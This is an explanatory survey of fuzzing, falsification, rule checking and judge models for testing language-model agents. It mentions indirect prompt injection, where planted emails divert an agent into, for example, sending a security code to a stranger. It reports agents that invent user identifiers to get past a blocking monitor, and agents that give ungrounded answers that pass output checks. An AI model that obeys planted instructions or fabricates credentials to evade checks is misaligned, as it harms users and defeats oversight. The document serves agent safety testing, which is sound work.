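# Fuzzing and falsification methods applied to language-model agents

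## What falsification and fuzzing need, and what a language-model agent is

Falsification and fuzzing are automated methods for finding inputs that make a system fail. Falsification comes from control engineering. An engineer writes a requirement for a cyber-physical system, which is a physical machine or process controlled by software, such as a car's cruise control. A program then uses a simulator to search for conditions in which the system breaks that requirement. Fuzzing comes from software testing. A fuzzer randomly changes stored inputs, runs the software on the results and checks for crashes. Both methods need to run the system, usually many times, but require little knowledge of how it works inside.

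Since 2023 researchers have applied falsification and fuzzing to language-model agents. Such an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as an email account or a booking system, reads what the tools return and decides what to do next. It can send money to the wrong account or forward a private document, so the people who deploy it want to find such failures before customers encounter them. Both methods were developed for systems such as gearboxes and file parsers. Whether they can help with agents depends on what they require, and falsification in particular requires a lot.

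### Falsification, with a worked example

Falsification centres on a simulator, which takes an initial state and an input signal and returns an output signal. A signal is a quantity that changes over time, such as the position of a car's accelerator pedal (an input) or the car's speed (an output). Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write this as s = f(x), where x is the sequence of disturbances that a tester feeds in (pedal positions, sensor noise, the behaviour of other drivers), s is the resulting sequence of states, and f is the simulator with the system running inside it. If s breaks the requirement, x is a counterexample.

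A safety property states that some bad event never happens, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Proving that no counterexample exists is much harder. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) point out that whether a system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, so proof methods work only for fairly simple systems or under special constraints. Falsification methods search for failures instead of attempting a proof.

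Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for quantities that change over time. Its smallest statements compare a quantity with a number, such as "speed is below 120". Larger statements are built from these with "and", "or" and "not", and with the time operators "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". For example, Corso and colleagues give the aviation requirement □(¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)), which means that two aircraft are never within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

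Read this way, a formula gives only a yes or a no. STL also defines a robustness score, a number computed from a formula and a trace (the record of one run). The score is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run breaks it, and its size gives the margin. The comparison v < 120 scores 120 − v. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over the time interval and "eventually" takes the maximum.

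For example, □[0,20](v < 120) means that a car's speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Its score is the minimum of 120 − v(t) for t between 0 and 20. The table below gives invented speeds for three different pedal inputs, with speed rising steadily between the instants shown.

| Run | 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, light throttle | 0 | 40 | 66 | 81 | 88 | 32 |
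| B, heavier throttle | 0 | 48 | 79 | 97 | 104 | 16 |
| C, full throttle | 0 | 55 | 91 | 112 | 123 | −3 |

Runs A and B both pass, so a tester who recorded only passes and failures would learn nothing by comparing them. But the difference in their scores suggests that more throttle brings the car closer to failing. A search that keeps increasing the throttle reaches a run like C, where the car exceeds the limit by 3.

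*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one common search method, simulated annealing. The program picks a random input, runs the simulator and computes the score, then changes the input slightly and runs again. A negative score ends the search. If the new score is lower but still positive, the changed input becomes the new starting point. If the score is higher, the program may still keep the changed input, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the rise in the score and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For example, if a change takes the search from B back to A, Δ is 16. The program accepts this change about one time in five at T = 10, but only about once in 3,000 at T = 2. Accepting higher scores early on lets the search leave places where every small change makes the car safer although a failure lies somewhere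 else.

The score has weaknesses even on the machines it was made for. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, then speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so the score is the larger of the scores for "not P" and "Q". Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the speed at 33. The engine part scores 400 and the speed part scores 2, so the overall score is 400. Raising the speed to 34 brings the speed part closer to a violation, but the overall score stays at 400, so the search gets no signal of that progress. Engineers call this the scale problem, and at least one current tool exists mainly to get around it.

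### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three testing tasks, the first of which is finding a failure. The other two also need a probability model p(x), which describes how likely each sequence of disturbances is in the real environment.

Strict falsification searches for any x for which f(x) breaks the requirement. Run C qualifies, however rarely anyone drives like that. Most-likely-failure analysis searches for the x with the largest p(x) among those that cause a failure. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers have used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, aims to find this x. An engineer with limited time would usually prefer the most likely failure, since a failure in ordinary traffic matters more than one that needs 20 seconds of full acceleration.

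Failure probability estimation computes a single number, P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]. Here ψ is the requirement, the bracketed term equals 1 when a run breaks it and 0 otherwise, and E averages over disturbances drawn from p. If drivers produce pedal traces like C once in 10,000 starts and no other trace fails, P_fail is 0.0001. Corso and colleagues tie this task to acceptance and certification, where someone has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use and a list of failures is not enough to settle the question.

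### The method in 2026

The yearly competition ARCH-COMP compares falsification tools on shared models. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which eight tools took part. The organisers offered a synthetic set and seven models: an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, a chain of five cars, the ground-collision avoidance of an F-16, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, of at most 1,500 simulations each, and each simulation covered 10 to 100 seconds of simulated time. Afterwards, one organiser checked whether the submitted inputs broke the requirement, where the checking software supported the model.

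The speed limit of 120 over 20 seconds is one of the transmission requirements. A tool controls two pedals, throttle from 0 to 100 and brake from 0 to 325, and in the stricter version of the contest it may change them only once every five seconds. In effect it searches over eight numbers. The results for that version vary a great deal:

| Tool | How it picks inputs | Trials with a failure, of 10 | Mean simulations in those trials |
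|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | at random | 0 | – |
| ARIsTEO | searches a cheap approximation of the model, then checks on the real one | 0 | – |
| ATheNA | mixes the robustness score with a hand-written one | 0 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, ConBO-LS | fits a statistical model of the score | 5 | 1,131.7 |
| ForeSee | picks parts of the formula to attack one at a time | 8 | 472.6 |
| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 10 | 30.7 |
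| Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X | divides the input space into regions | 10 | 30.5 |
| GLLMPro | asks the language model GPT-5 for candidates | 10 | 1 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because ConBO-LS, for example, had to share its 1,500 simulations among all ten transmission requirements. But random sampling ran 15,000 simulations without finding a failure, while three methods needed about 30 or fewer to find one. Part-X also estimates how much of the input space leads to failure, and its upper bound here is about 0.06 per cent. Guiding the search helps when failures are that rare, but hardly matters when they are common. Random sampling broke a requirement about staying in third gear after 1.5 simulations on average.

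GLLMPro's perfect result may not be a good measure of how well it searches. The prompt kept the original signal names, so the model could use common sense about cars to predict that full throttle and no brake would produce a high speed. The failing inputs probably have that combination. Using common sense in place of an optimiser is useful, but the result is little evidence of how GLLMPro would perform on requirements where common sense doesn't suggest which inputs to try.

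Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. No tool found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement that pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 in the last five seconds, which leaves open whether the condenser is safe or the searches were too weak. Stanford AI Lab, whose researchers wrote much of the survey by Corso and colleagues, lists how much confidence a tester can take from a search that finds no failure as one of the field's unsolved problems.

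### The greybox fuzzing loop

Fuzzing began with a much cruder idea of failure. Ichikawa (2025) recounts its origin in *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing*. Barton Miller and colleagues had seen noise on a remote login line crash their programs, and in 1990 they fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities. Between 25 and 33 per cent of the utilities crashed or hung. The test needed no specification, because a crash is a failure whatever the program is for.

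Purely random input soon reaches its limits. Ichikawa gives the example of a function with a branch that runs only if a 32-bit number equals one particular value. A random guess hits that value once in about 4.3 billion tries. A whitebox fuzzer would analyse the code and work the value out, at a considerable cost in computing time. Greybox fuzzing takes a middle course: it records a little information about each run and uses it to decide which inputs to build on. Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025), in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe the loop as AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers, carries it out:

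1. The fuzzer picks a seed, a stored input, from its collection. A person usually writes the first few seeds. Short seeds, and seeds the fuzzer has not picked before, have better chances.
2. It decides how many mutants to make from this seed. This number is the seed's energy, and it ranges from 16 to many thousands.
3. It makes each mutant by applying a random series of 2 to 16 changes. AFL++ has 32 kinds of change, from flipping one bit to deleting a whole block or copying a block from another seed.
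4. It runs the program on the mutant and records which parts of the code the run reached.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the mutant for a person to inspect. If the run reached code that no earlier run had reached, the mutant joins the collection as a new seed. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.

The last step distinguishes greybox fuzzing from blind guessing. The fuzzer keeps an input that gets one step further into the program, and inputs derived from it may get further still. The fuzzer's designers choose what counts as new. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury) explains that AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, looks at jumps between blocks of code and at roughly how often each jump happens. An input is interesting if it makes a jump occur twice where it used to occur once, but not if it only raises the count from 101 to 102, since otherwise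 the collection would fill up with near-duplicates.

Energy matters because most mutants are uninteresting. Böhme and colleagues suggest that when a fuzzer mutates a valid image file, perhaps 90 per cent of the results end up in the code that rejects invalid images, and that the share may be 99.999 per cent when it mutates an invalid one. AFL gave nearly every seed a high, constant energy, often about 80,000 mutants. Böhme and colleagues wrote a variant, AFLFast, that gives a seed little energy at first and exponentially more each time it is chosen again. It also gives less energy to seeds whose path through the code many other inputs already take. In 24-hour runs, AFLFast exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed.

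Greybox fuzzing looks for new behavior, while falsification looks for inputs that bring the system closer to a stated failure. A fuzzer doesn't measure how close it is to a failure, so it compensates by trying many inputs. Kitsios and colleagues mention hundreds of millions of mutations. That many runs is impractical for an agent, since every run involves several calls to a large model. At one cent a run, a hundred million runs would cost a million dollars. Fuzzers can also use crashes as a ready-made oracle, the means of deciding whether a run has failed, but an agent that pays the wrong person does not crash. Novelty feedback may transfer better. VeriGrey, a greybox fuzzer for agents, takes its feedback from the tools an agent calls.

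### The agent and its loop

A language model by itself turns text into text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls this program a harness or scaffold. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model replies with either a message or a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit.

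Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to Friday. The model calls a calendar search, which returns an entry for Wednesday at ten. It then checks Friday, finds the morning full, and either picks an afternoon slot or asks the user. These messages, calls and results form the trace. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. For example, an agent may tell its user that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. The system under test is the model and the harness together, because a change to either can change what happens.

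A model receives everything it reads as text in a single stream, including both the instructions it should follow and the emails or web pages it should treat only as information. It has no formal way to tell them apart. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in material the agent will read, in order to divert it from its user's task.

Much of the research on testing agents uses one of two ready-made environments. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the one for prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to a stranger, gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated environment,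 and in some tasks the agent's answer, to decide whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

The other environment tests customer service. In *τ-bench* (2024), a second language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help within a company's rules while it reads and changes a simulated database. The first version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. The benchmark judges success by comparing the final database with a target. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added telephone support in which the customer can also operate tools. The March 2026 version, announced in *𝜏³-Bench* by Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, adds banking and voice calls. It also fixes older tasks, some of which had listed the wrong actions as correct.

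### Five things falsification takes for granted

A gearbox model suits falsification almost by construction. An agent strains each of the assumptions that make the method work.

Writing s = f(x) makes sense only if the same disturbances always lead to the same run, so Corso and colleagues hold the system and its environment fixed. This repeatability also lets the ARCH organisers check a reported failure from its input. A language-model agent, however, may act differently on the same request. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. A counterexample for such an agent is therefore an input with a failure rate. When the score drops after a mutation, the tester cannot tell from one run whether the mutation or chance caused the drop.

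The search needs a bounded space. Elimelech and colleagues find that falsification work almost always assumes a "box", a fixed number of parameters that each vary continuously within a range, like the two pedals. Several standard optimisers have no natural way to handle anything else. But agents read text, which doesn't vary continuously. Their own proposal may fit agents better. It uses a description of the whole environment, meaning everything outside the system that can affect it, as the input and lets the simulation generate what the system observes. For an agent, the description could cover the contents of an inbox and the aims of a user.

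A simulator must be faithful enough that a failure inside it would also be a failure in the real world, and it must be practical to run hundreds of times. The F-16 model in the ARCH competition is a set of differential equations, derived from physics, over 16 variables. A simulated inbox is easy to write because a real inbox is also software, but the people who write the emails are harder to simulate.

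The specification has to yield a score. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that requirements can be stated in ordinary language, but engineers prefer formal languages because they are less ambiguous and a computer can turn them into numbers. The usual robustness score assumes continuous quantities such as speed. AgentDojo's checks return only success or failure, so they can't express a difference like the one between 32 and 16. Even a yes-or-no rule can misjudge a particular case. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better solution than the one the test expected.

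Finally, the probability model p(x) defines the most likely failure and the failure probability. A tester who only needs to find some failure can do without it. Engineers build such models from expert knowledge or recorded data. For an agent, p(x) would have to cover every request users might type and every document the agent might open, including documents from attackers, who choose wording that makes their attacks work.

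## Deciding what counts as a failure without a formal specification

Fuzzing and falsification need an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a given behaviour is a failure. Testers call the difficulty of getting a reliable one the oracle problem. They can largely solve it for file parsers by looking for crashes, and for gearboxes by checking behaviour against formulas, but it is severe for language models. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies and pointed to two causes: many tasks have several acceptable answers, and developers often state requirements in words like "helpful" or "harmless", which are hard to turn into exact tests.

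An agent is easier to check than a chatbot in one respect, because a program can inspect its tool calls directly. But whether a call was right usually depends on what came before it. A $500 transfer, for example, is correct if the user requested it but a serious failure if the agent was following instructions in a planted email, even though the two calls look identical.

Automated search makes the problem harder because the oracle has to work on scenarios that a fuzzer generated and nobody has read. With a hundred fixed scenarios, a tester can write down the right result for each. The substitutes for a specification described below are ordered from most to least exact, and the less exact ones are generally easier to apply to new scenarios.

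### Checks on the final state

The most exact substitute for a formal specification is code that checks the final state, as in AgentDojo. If the task is to pay the rent, for example, the code can check that there is exactly one new payment, with the right recipient and amount. This code always returns the same result for the same final state, so any errors come from how it was written, like those the maintainers of τ-bench had to fix.

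A final-state check also does not cover how the agent reached that state, so an agent passes even if it reads a private file along the way without changing anything, or simply guesses correctly. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) measured how common such guessing can be by giving agents file-reading tools and asking 160 questions about where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public code repositories. With ordinary instructions, the model Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7 per cent of runs, but every one of those answers included at least one name or file path that did not appear in anything the agent had read. A check on the answers alone would have passed these runs, although the agent had apparently filled in at least part of each answer from memory. Across the models tested, correct answers fell from 52 per cent on the most popular repositories to 24 per cent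 on the least popular, which fits that explanation, although popular repositories also differ in size and complexity.

The main drawback for fuzzing is that each check is specific to one task. In AgentDojo, a tester can freely vary the text the attacker plants, because the user's task doesn't change and the check remains valid. But if the tester changes the user's request from "pay the rent" to "pay half the rent", someone has to change the check too.

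### Rules over the order of tool calls

A rule about the trace can apply to every task at once. Elkoussy and Perez's language, AgentLTL, is a relative of signal temporal logic that works on a list of tool calls instead of a continuous signal. Each entry in the list holds the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position. Their introductory example is

G(search → F cite)

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Every search must at some point be followed by a citation. The trace search, cite, search, answer breaks the rule, because no citation follows the second search.

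The example also shows that a formula can easily fail to capture what its author meant. The trace "search, search, cite" satisfies the rule, since a single citation comes after both searches. If the author meant that the agent must cite each source it finds, the formula has to range over the sources. AgentLTL allows this because a rule can begin with "for every value x that appears in the trace", so an author can write "the agent eventually writes back every file it reads". Rules can also fix the number of calls, require particular arguments, forbid one branch of a procedure or set a maximum number of steps between two calls.

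A checker can confirm some violations as soon as they happen. If an agent calls a forbidden tool, for example, nothing it does later can undo the violation. But the checker cannot report a missing citation until the run ends, because the agent might still supply it. This delay is not a serious problem for testing, because agent runs end. It matters more to developers who want to block a bad call before it takes effect.

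To test the language, Elkoussy and Perez wrote 12 procedures involving loops, branches and lists, each at five levels of difficulty. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like tool_a, so a model cannot rely on familiarity with them. A correct run takes between 2 and 50 calls. A program carries out each procedure, records the correct trace and derives the rules from it. Seven models each made 360 runs. The compliance score in the table is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied. The next section covers how to use such scores to guide a search.

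| Model | Compliance score | Full-order rules satisfied | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 45.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 29.2% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 11.9% | 55.6% |

Qwen3-Next-80B mostly followed the procedure but got most answers wrong, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was nearly always right but rarely made its calls in the full prescribed order. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the order violations to shortcuts, such as sending calls in one batch when the procedure required them one at a time. Such a shortcut may be harmless with arithmetic tools, but it could be fatal in a clinic, where the check for dangerous drug interactions has to come before the prescription. The rules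 come from a single correct trace, so they penalise any departure from its order, whether or not the order matters.

They also used the rules to intervene during runs. In one version, the harness blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it exactly. Compliance rose for five of the seven models. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations of one rule, and three models scored lower with it than with no intervention. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the compliance score as half of its reward, and its share of correct answers on the benchmark rose from 13.4 to 57.2 per cent. This suggests the score measures something useful, although another quarter of the reward was for correct answers.

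### Who writes the rules, and about what

A program could generate the rules for the 12 procedures, but in a real deployment an expert has to write them or a language model has to translate them from ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic survey of 38 studies, describes this step as the bottleneck of the whole field. It cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. 96.1 per cent of the translations were well formed, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models probably do better, but a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning still produces a clean report and false confidence.

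Dantas and colleagues also compared seven systems that verify or enforce rules for agents, and the coverage is uneven. Five have been explicitly evaluated on rules about the order of actions, and most also cover the safety of individual tool calls. Only one has been evaluated against adversaries, and one partly handles several agents acting together. None fully checks whether the credentials an agent supplies (account numbers or user identifiers) are genuine, and only one does so partly. AgentLTL's own rule types leave out timing, resource use, privacy and coordination between agents.

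Credentials are probably the easiest of these gaps to close. Elkoussy and Perez already have a grounding rule that requires every name, path and number in an answer to appear in an earlier tool result. A similar rule could require every account number in a tool call to appear in the user's request or an earlier tool result. It would flag invented numbers but not real ones that an attacker had planted.

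### Relations between runs

All the rules so far apply to a single trace, but some requirements can only be checked by comparing two runs. For example, if an agent screens job applications, changing only the applicant's name should not change its recommendation.

Metamorphic testing checks requirements of this kind. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication:

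R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs to the system under test, f, stand in the relation R_i, then its outputs must stand in the relation R_o. For example, if f squares a number and x₂ = −x₁, then f(x₁) and f(x₂) must be equal. A tester can use this relation to find a bug in f without knowing the correct square of any number.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in their inbox. The tester runs the request once, adds an unrelated newsletter to the inbox and runs it again. The payments should be the same. If the tester instead doubles the amount on the invoice, the payment should double. Neither test needs anyone to write down the correct payment, so both work on inboxes generated by a fuzzer. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) suggests a relation for multi-agent systems: under well-defined conditions, changing the order in which the system calls its agents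 should not change the final answer.

The best evidence on how often such tests err comes from language tasks, not agents. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from the literature and implemented 36 of them, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using question answering, logical inference, sentiment analysis and extracting relationships from text. The outputs broke the relation in 18 per cent of tests on average, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 per cent.

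The three researchers then examined more than 900 of these violations by hand. The model had really misbehaved in 62 per cent of them, and about 38 per cent were false alarms. The paper's introduction mentions a "true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", but the detailed results show that this figure is the share of real failures, despite the "FP" label. If the same share held for all the tests, 100 tests would produce about 18 alarms, of which 11 would be real. This estimate is rough because the researchers took equal numbers of violations from every combination of model, task and relation, including combinations that seldom raise an alarm.

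Most false alarms arose because the change to the input altered its meaning, or failed to alter it when it should have. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and the relation still required the same answer. Other false alarms arose because the software compared outputs by measuring text similarity and sometimes treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers. This second problem should be less common with agents, because a program can compare two payments exactly, but the first would remain.

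Missed failures are a bigger weakness. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice satisfies the relation. Cho and colleagues had correct answers for the original inputs, so they could count these cases. In about 27 per cent of all tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held. In about 10 per cent, it was wrong and the test raised an alarm. Metamorphic testing therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. Alarms in another 11 per cent of all tests partly made up for this. In those tests the original answer was right, and the alarm often came from a wrong answer to the altered input.

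An agent can also fail a test by chance, because each of its many steps can vary between runs. In one study that reran every failing test nine times, only 28 per cent failed in all ten runs. If an agent makes different payments on two inputs that differ only by a newsletter, the tester should therefore rerun both before concluding that the newsletter caused the difference.

### Judge models

A judge model reads a trace and decides whether it meets a requirement written in ordinary language. It accepts any requirement that someone can put into words, including "greet the customer warmly", and needs no new code for a new scenario. It is therefore the easiest oracle to combine with a fuzzer, although its verdicts are the hardest to trust.

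Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested judges on rules about events over time, such as "If a valid invoice is received it must eventually be paid". An agent complies whether it pays at once or months later, so the judge has to keep track of the invoice until it is paid. In their first experiments, agents delivered packages, cooked meals or took measurements in text-based simulations under such rules, and judges looked for violations in the logs. Alamdari and colleagues compared the judges with a system in which a language model only noted which basic facts held at each step, such as "the agent has picked up package 1", and an ordinary program applied the rule, written as a temporal formula, to those notes.

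Having a model take notes for a program worked better than using a model as a judge in all three simulations. Even small models taking notes outperformed the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges a perfect list of the facts at each step did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was evidently reasoning about the sequence.

A second set of experiments isolated that difficulty. The logs consisted of random observations, such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and the judge had to decide whether event B occurred at some step after event A. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time. Alamdari and colleagues varied the gap between A and B from 1 step to 1,000. Smaller models became less accurate at a gap of about 10 steps and fell almost to the level of guessing. Frontier models stayed accurate on this simple rule,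 but their accuracy also declined as the gap grew when a more complex rule nested several time conditions inside one another.

The models also got worse as the number of rules to check in one log rose from 1 to 20. The smaller models got worse even on simple rules, and the frontier models got worse on complex ones. A judge that is right about each rule 95 per cent of the time would get all 20 right only about 36 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent.

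These judges had no tools. A current model could avoid much of the problem by writing a short script to check the order of events, which would in effect be a temporal rule. That seems the better way to use a judge when the requirement is about order. The judge's ability to read ordinary language is more valuable for deciding whether a greeting was warm.

Rules and judges can also disagree for good reasons. In their repository experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked a judge whether the tool results supported each answer, and averaged five verdicts. The judge found support for 6.4 per cent of the answers, while the grounding rule passed 20.9 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the rule automatically passes a refusal that names no function or file, since it contains nothing to check.

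### An easy requirement and a hard one

Consider two instructions for a coding agent: "never delete a file outside the project folder" and "do only what the user would want".

Suppose the rule is that an agent must not delete files outside its working folder. If the agent has a delete tool, a program can read the path from each call and check whether it lies inside the folder. But most coding agents can also run shell commands, so they can delete a file through a script, move it or empty it. Comparing the disk before and after the run catches all of these, but misses a file that the agent deleted and then restored. So the tester needs both checks, and has to decide whether emptying a file counts as deleting it. The rule then applies to any scenario a fuzzer can produce, though it will still raise some false alarms, for instance when the user has asked the agent to clear out an old download.

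The second instruction cannot be translated this way, because what the user would want depends on preferences that do not appear in the trace and that the user may never have stated. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a vague description of behaviour may be hard to capture in any formula, and that choosing what to encode also means choosing whose interests count.

Within a single test, the tester invents the user and so knows what the user wants. Suppose Ana wants her dentist's appointment moved to Friday afternoon and everything else left alone. An exact check then passes only if that appointment moves to a time on Friday afternoon and nothing else changes. AgentDojo and τ-bench use checks like this, written by hand for each scenario. People can't write them fast enough for a search that generates thousands of scenarios. The search can reuse each check by making only changes that should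 not affect the result, such as adding junk mail to Ana's inbox, which amounts to a metamorphic relation. For entirely new scenarios, a judge model is often the only option left.

### Failures that no agent could avoid

A run can violate a rule even when the agent has no fault, meaning a defect that someone could repair, so correctly identifying a violation does not show what to fix. If a user asks for a flight that arrives before noon and costs less than $200, and no such flight exists, every agent will fail a test that requires a booking, and retraining the model will not help.

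Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, built a tool called AIProbe to separate the two. Differential testing means giving the same input to two independent systems and comparing the results. AIProbe works as follows:

1. It generates varied environments and tasks. It divides the range of each adjustable setting into equal intervals and samples from every interval, so that the tests cover the whole range.
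2. A planner that knows nothing about the agent's model or training looks for a safe sequence of actions that completes the task. It tries actions in the simulator and backs up when they lead somewhere bad.
3. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the planner finds no solution, AIProbe attributes it to the environment.

Mehta and colleagues tried this on games and simulated control problems, none of which involved a language model. In one game, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping on lava. Of 10,000 generated tasks, about 6,815 had no safe route that the planner could find. The standard agent solved all the rest, so a tester who blamed it for every failure would have reported thousands of faults it did not have. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's model, it failed about 2,138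 of the solvable tasks, and these failures could be attributed to the agent. The share of impossible tasks varies a great deal between domains, and in a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance it was about 25 in 10,000.

The label "impossible" means that a search limited to an hour and a half per task found no solution, so some of these tasks may still be solvable. The method is harder to apply to language-model agents, because a planner can enumerate "turn left", "turn right" and "move forward" but not every email that an agent might write. A practical substitute is to prove that a task is possible with a reference solution from its designer, or with a successful run by any other agent or person. Even a hundred failed runs are only weak evidence that a task is impossible.

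Whether a failure counts also depends on what the agent could have known. Suppose a payment tool times out. In one version of the test the payment went through before the timeout, and in another it did not. The agent sees the same error message in both and can't look up past payments. Retrying pays the bill twice in the first version, while giving up leaves it unpaid in the second. A planner that can try an action, observe the result and backtrack will solve both versions, so AIProbe would classify both failures as avoidable. But an agent that sees only the error message can't reliably get both right. It could stop and tell the user that the payment's status is unclear, and whether that counts as a success depends on the specification. Most tasks for language-model agents allow an honest response like this, and a test that doesn't credit it will produce many false positives.

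### How far written rules can go

One view is that testers can write useful rules for most of the actions that matter. Only a few tools let an agent do serious damage, namely those that move money, delete data, send messages or run code, and rules for them are often short. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of requiring human authorisation for any transaction above $10,000. The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports that AgentSpec, a system that enforces rules while an agent runs, prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents. Another such system, Agent-C, raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of its actions from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks it completed from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

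The opposing view is that the worst failures are the ones nobody wrote a rule for. The best evidence for it in the same survey is an experiment on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents tried others, and in particular they invented user identifiers to get past authentication. The seven systems the survey compares hardly cover credentials.

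None of this evidence is strong. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating both to the claim that enforcement achieves full compliance and to the τ-bench result, which comes from one study of two fairly small models. The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because whether a rule can capture a harm depends mainly on whether the harm is visible in the name, arguments or order of the tool calls. An oversized transfer is visible there, but a courteous email that misleads its recipient isn't. Neither is a payment of the right size to a plausible but wrong account, unless someone checks where the account number came from.

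A violation of a well-written rule is worth investigating, but a search that finds no violations supports only a narrow conclusion about the rules it used. Rules are best at catching known failures when they recur. For example, it was easy to write a rule against invented identifiers once someone had seen them. Finding new kinds of failure still takes a person, or an auditor model that makes up its own scenarios, to read traces without a fixed list of failures to look for. Testers could measure how much the existing rules miss by collecting failures that people first noticed in real use and counting how many the rules would have flagged.

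## Scores that tell a search how close it is to a failure

A pass-or-fail rule can detect a failure but does little to help a search find one. If an agent passes on 200 different inboxes, the tester has no reason to base the next inbox on any particular one. The guided tools in the transmission example instead had a score that fell as the car sped up.

Most rule languages for agents produce no such score. In Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL, a trace either satisfies a rule or does not. The rules of Agent-C, an enforcement system, can compare numbers, such as an amount with a limit. But *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) translates them into first-order logic, which records whether a trace satisfies a rule but not by what margin. Dantas and colleagues find that temporal logic dominates the work on agents, and they describe robustness scores as a natural fit for physical systems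 and robots. The margin is easy to restore when a rule contains a number, but it is less clear whether the resulting score helps a search.

### A payment rule with a margin

Suppose a payment agent must not transfer more than 500 euros without the user's confirmation. To compute a run's robustness score, the tester subtracts the amount of each unconfirmed transfer from 500 and takes the smallest result.

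| Run | Transfers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 480, unconfirmed | 20 |
| B | 480 and 510, both unconfirmed | −10 |
| C | 510, confirmed | no unconfirmed transfers |
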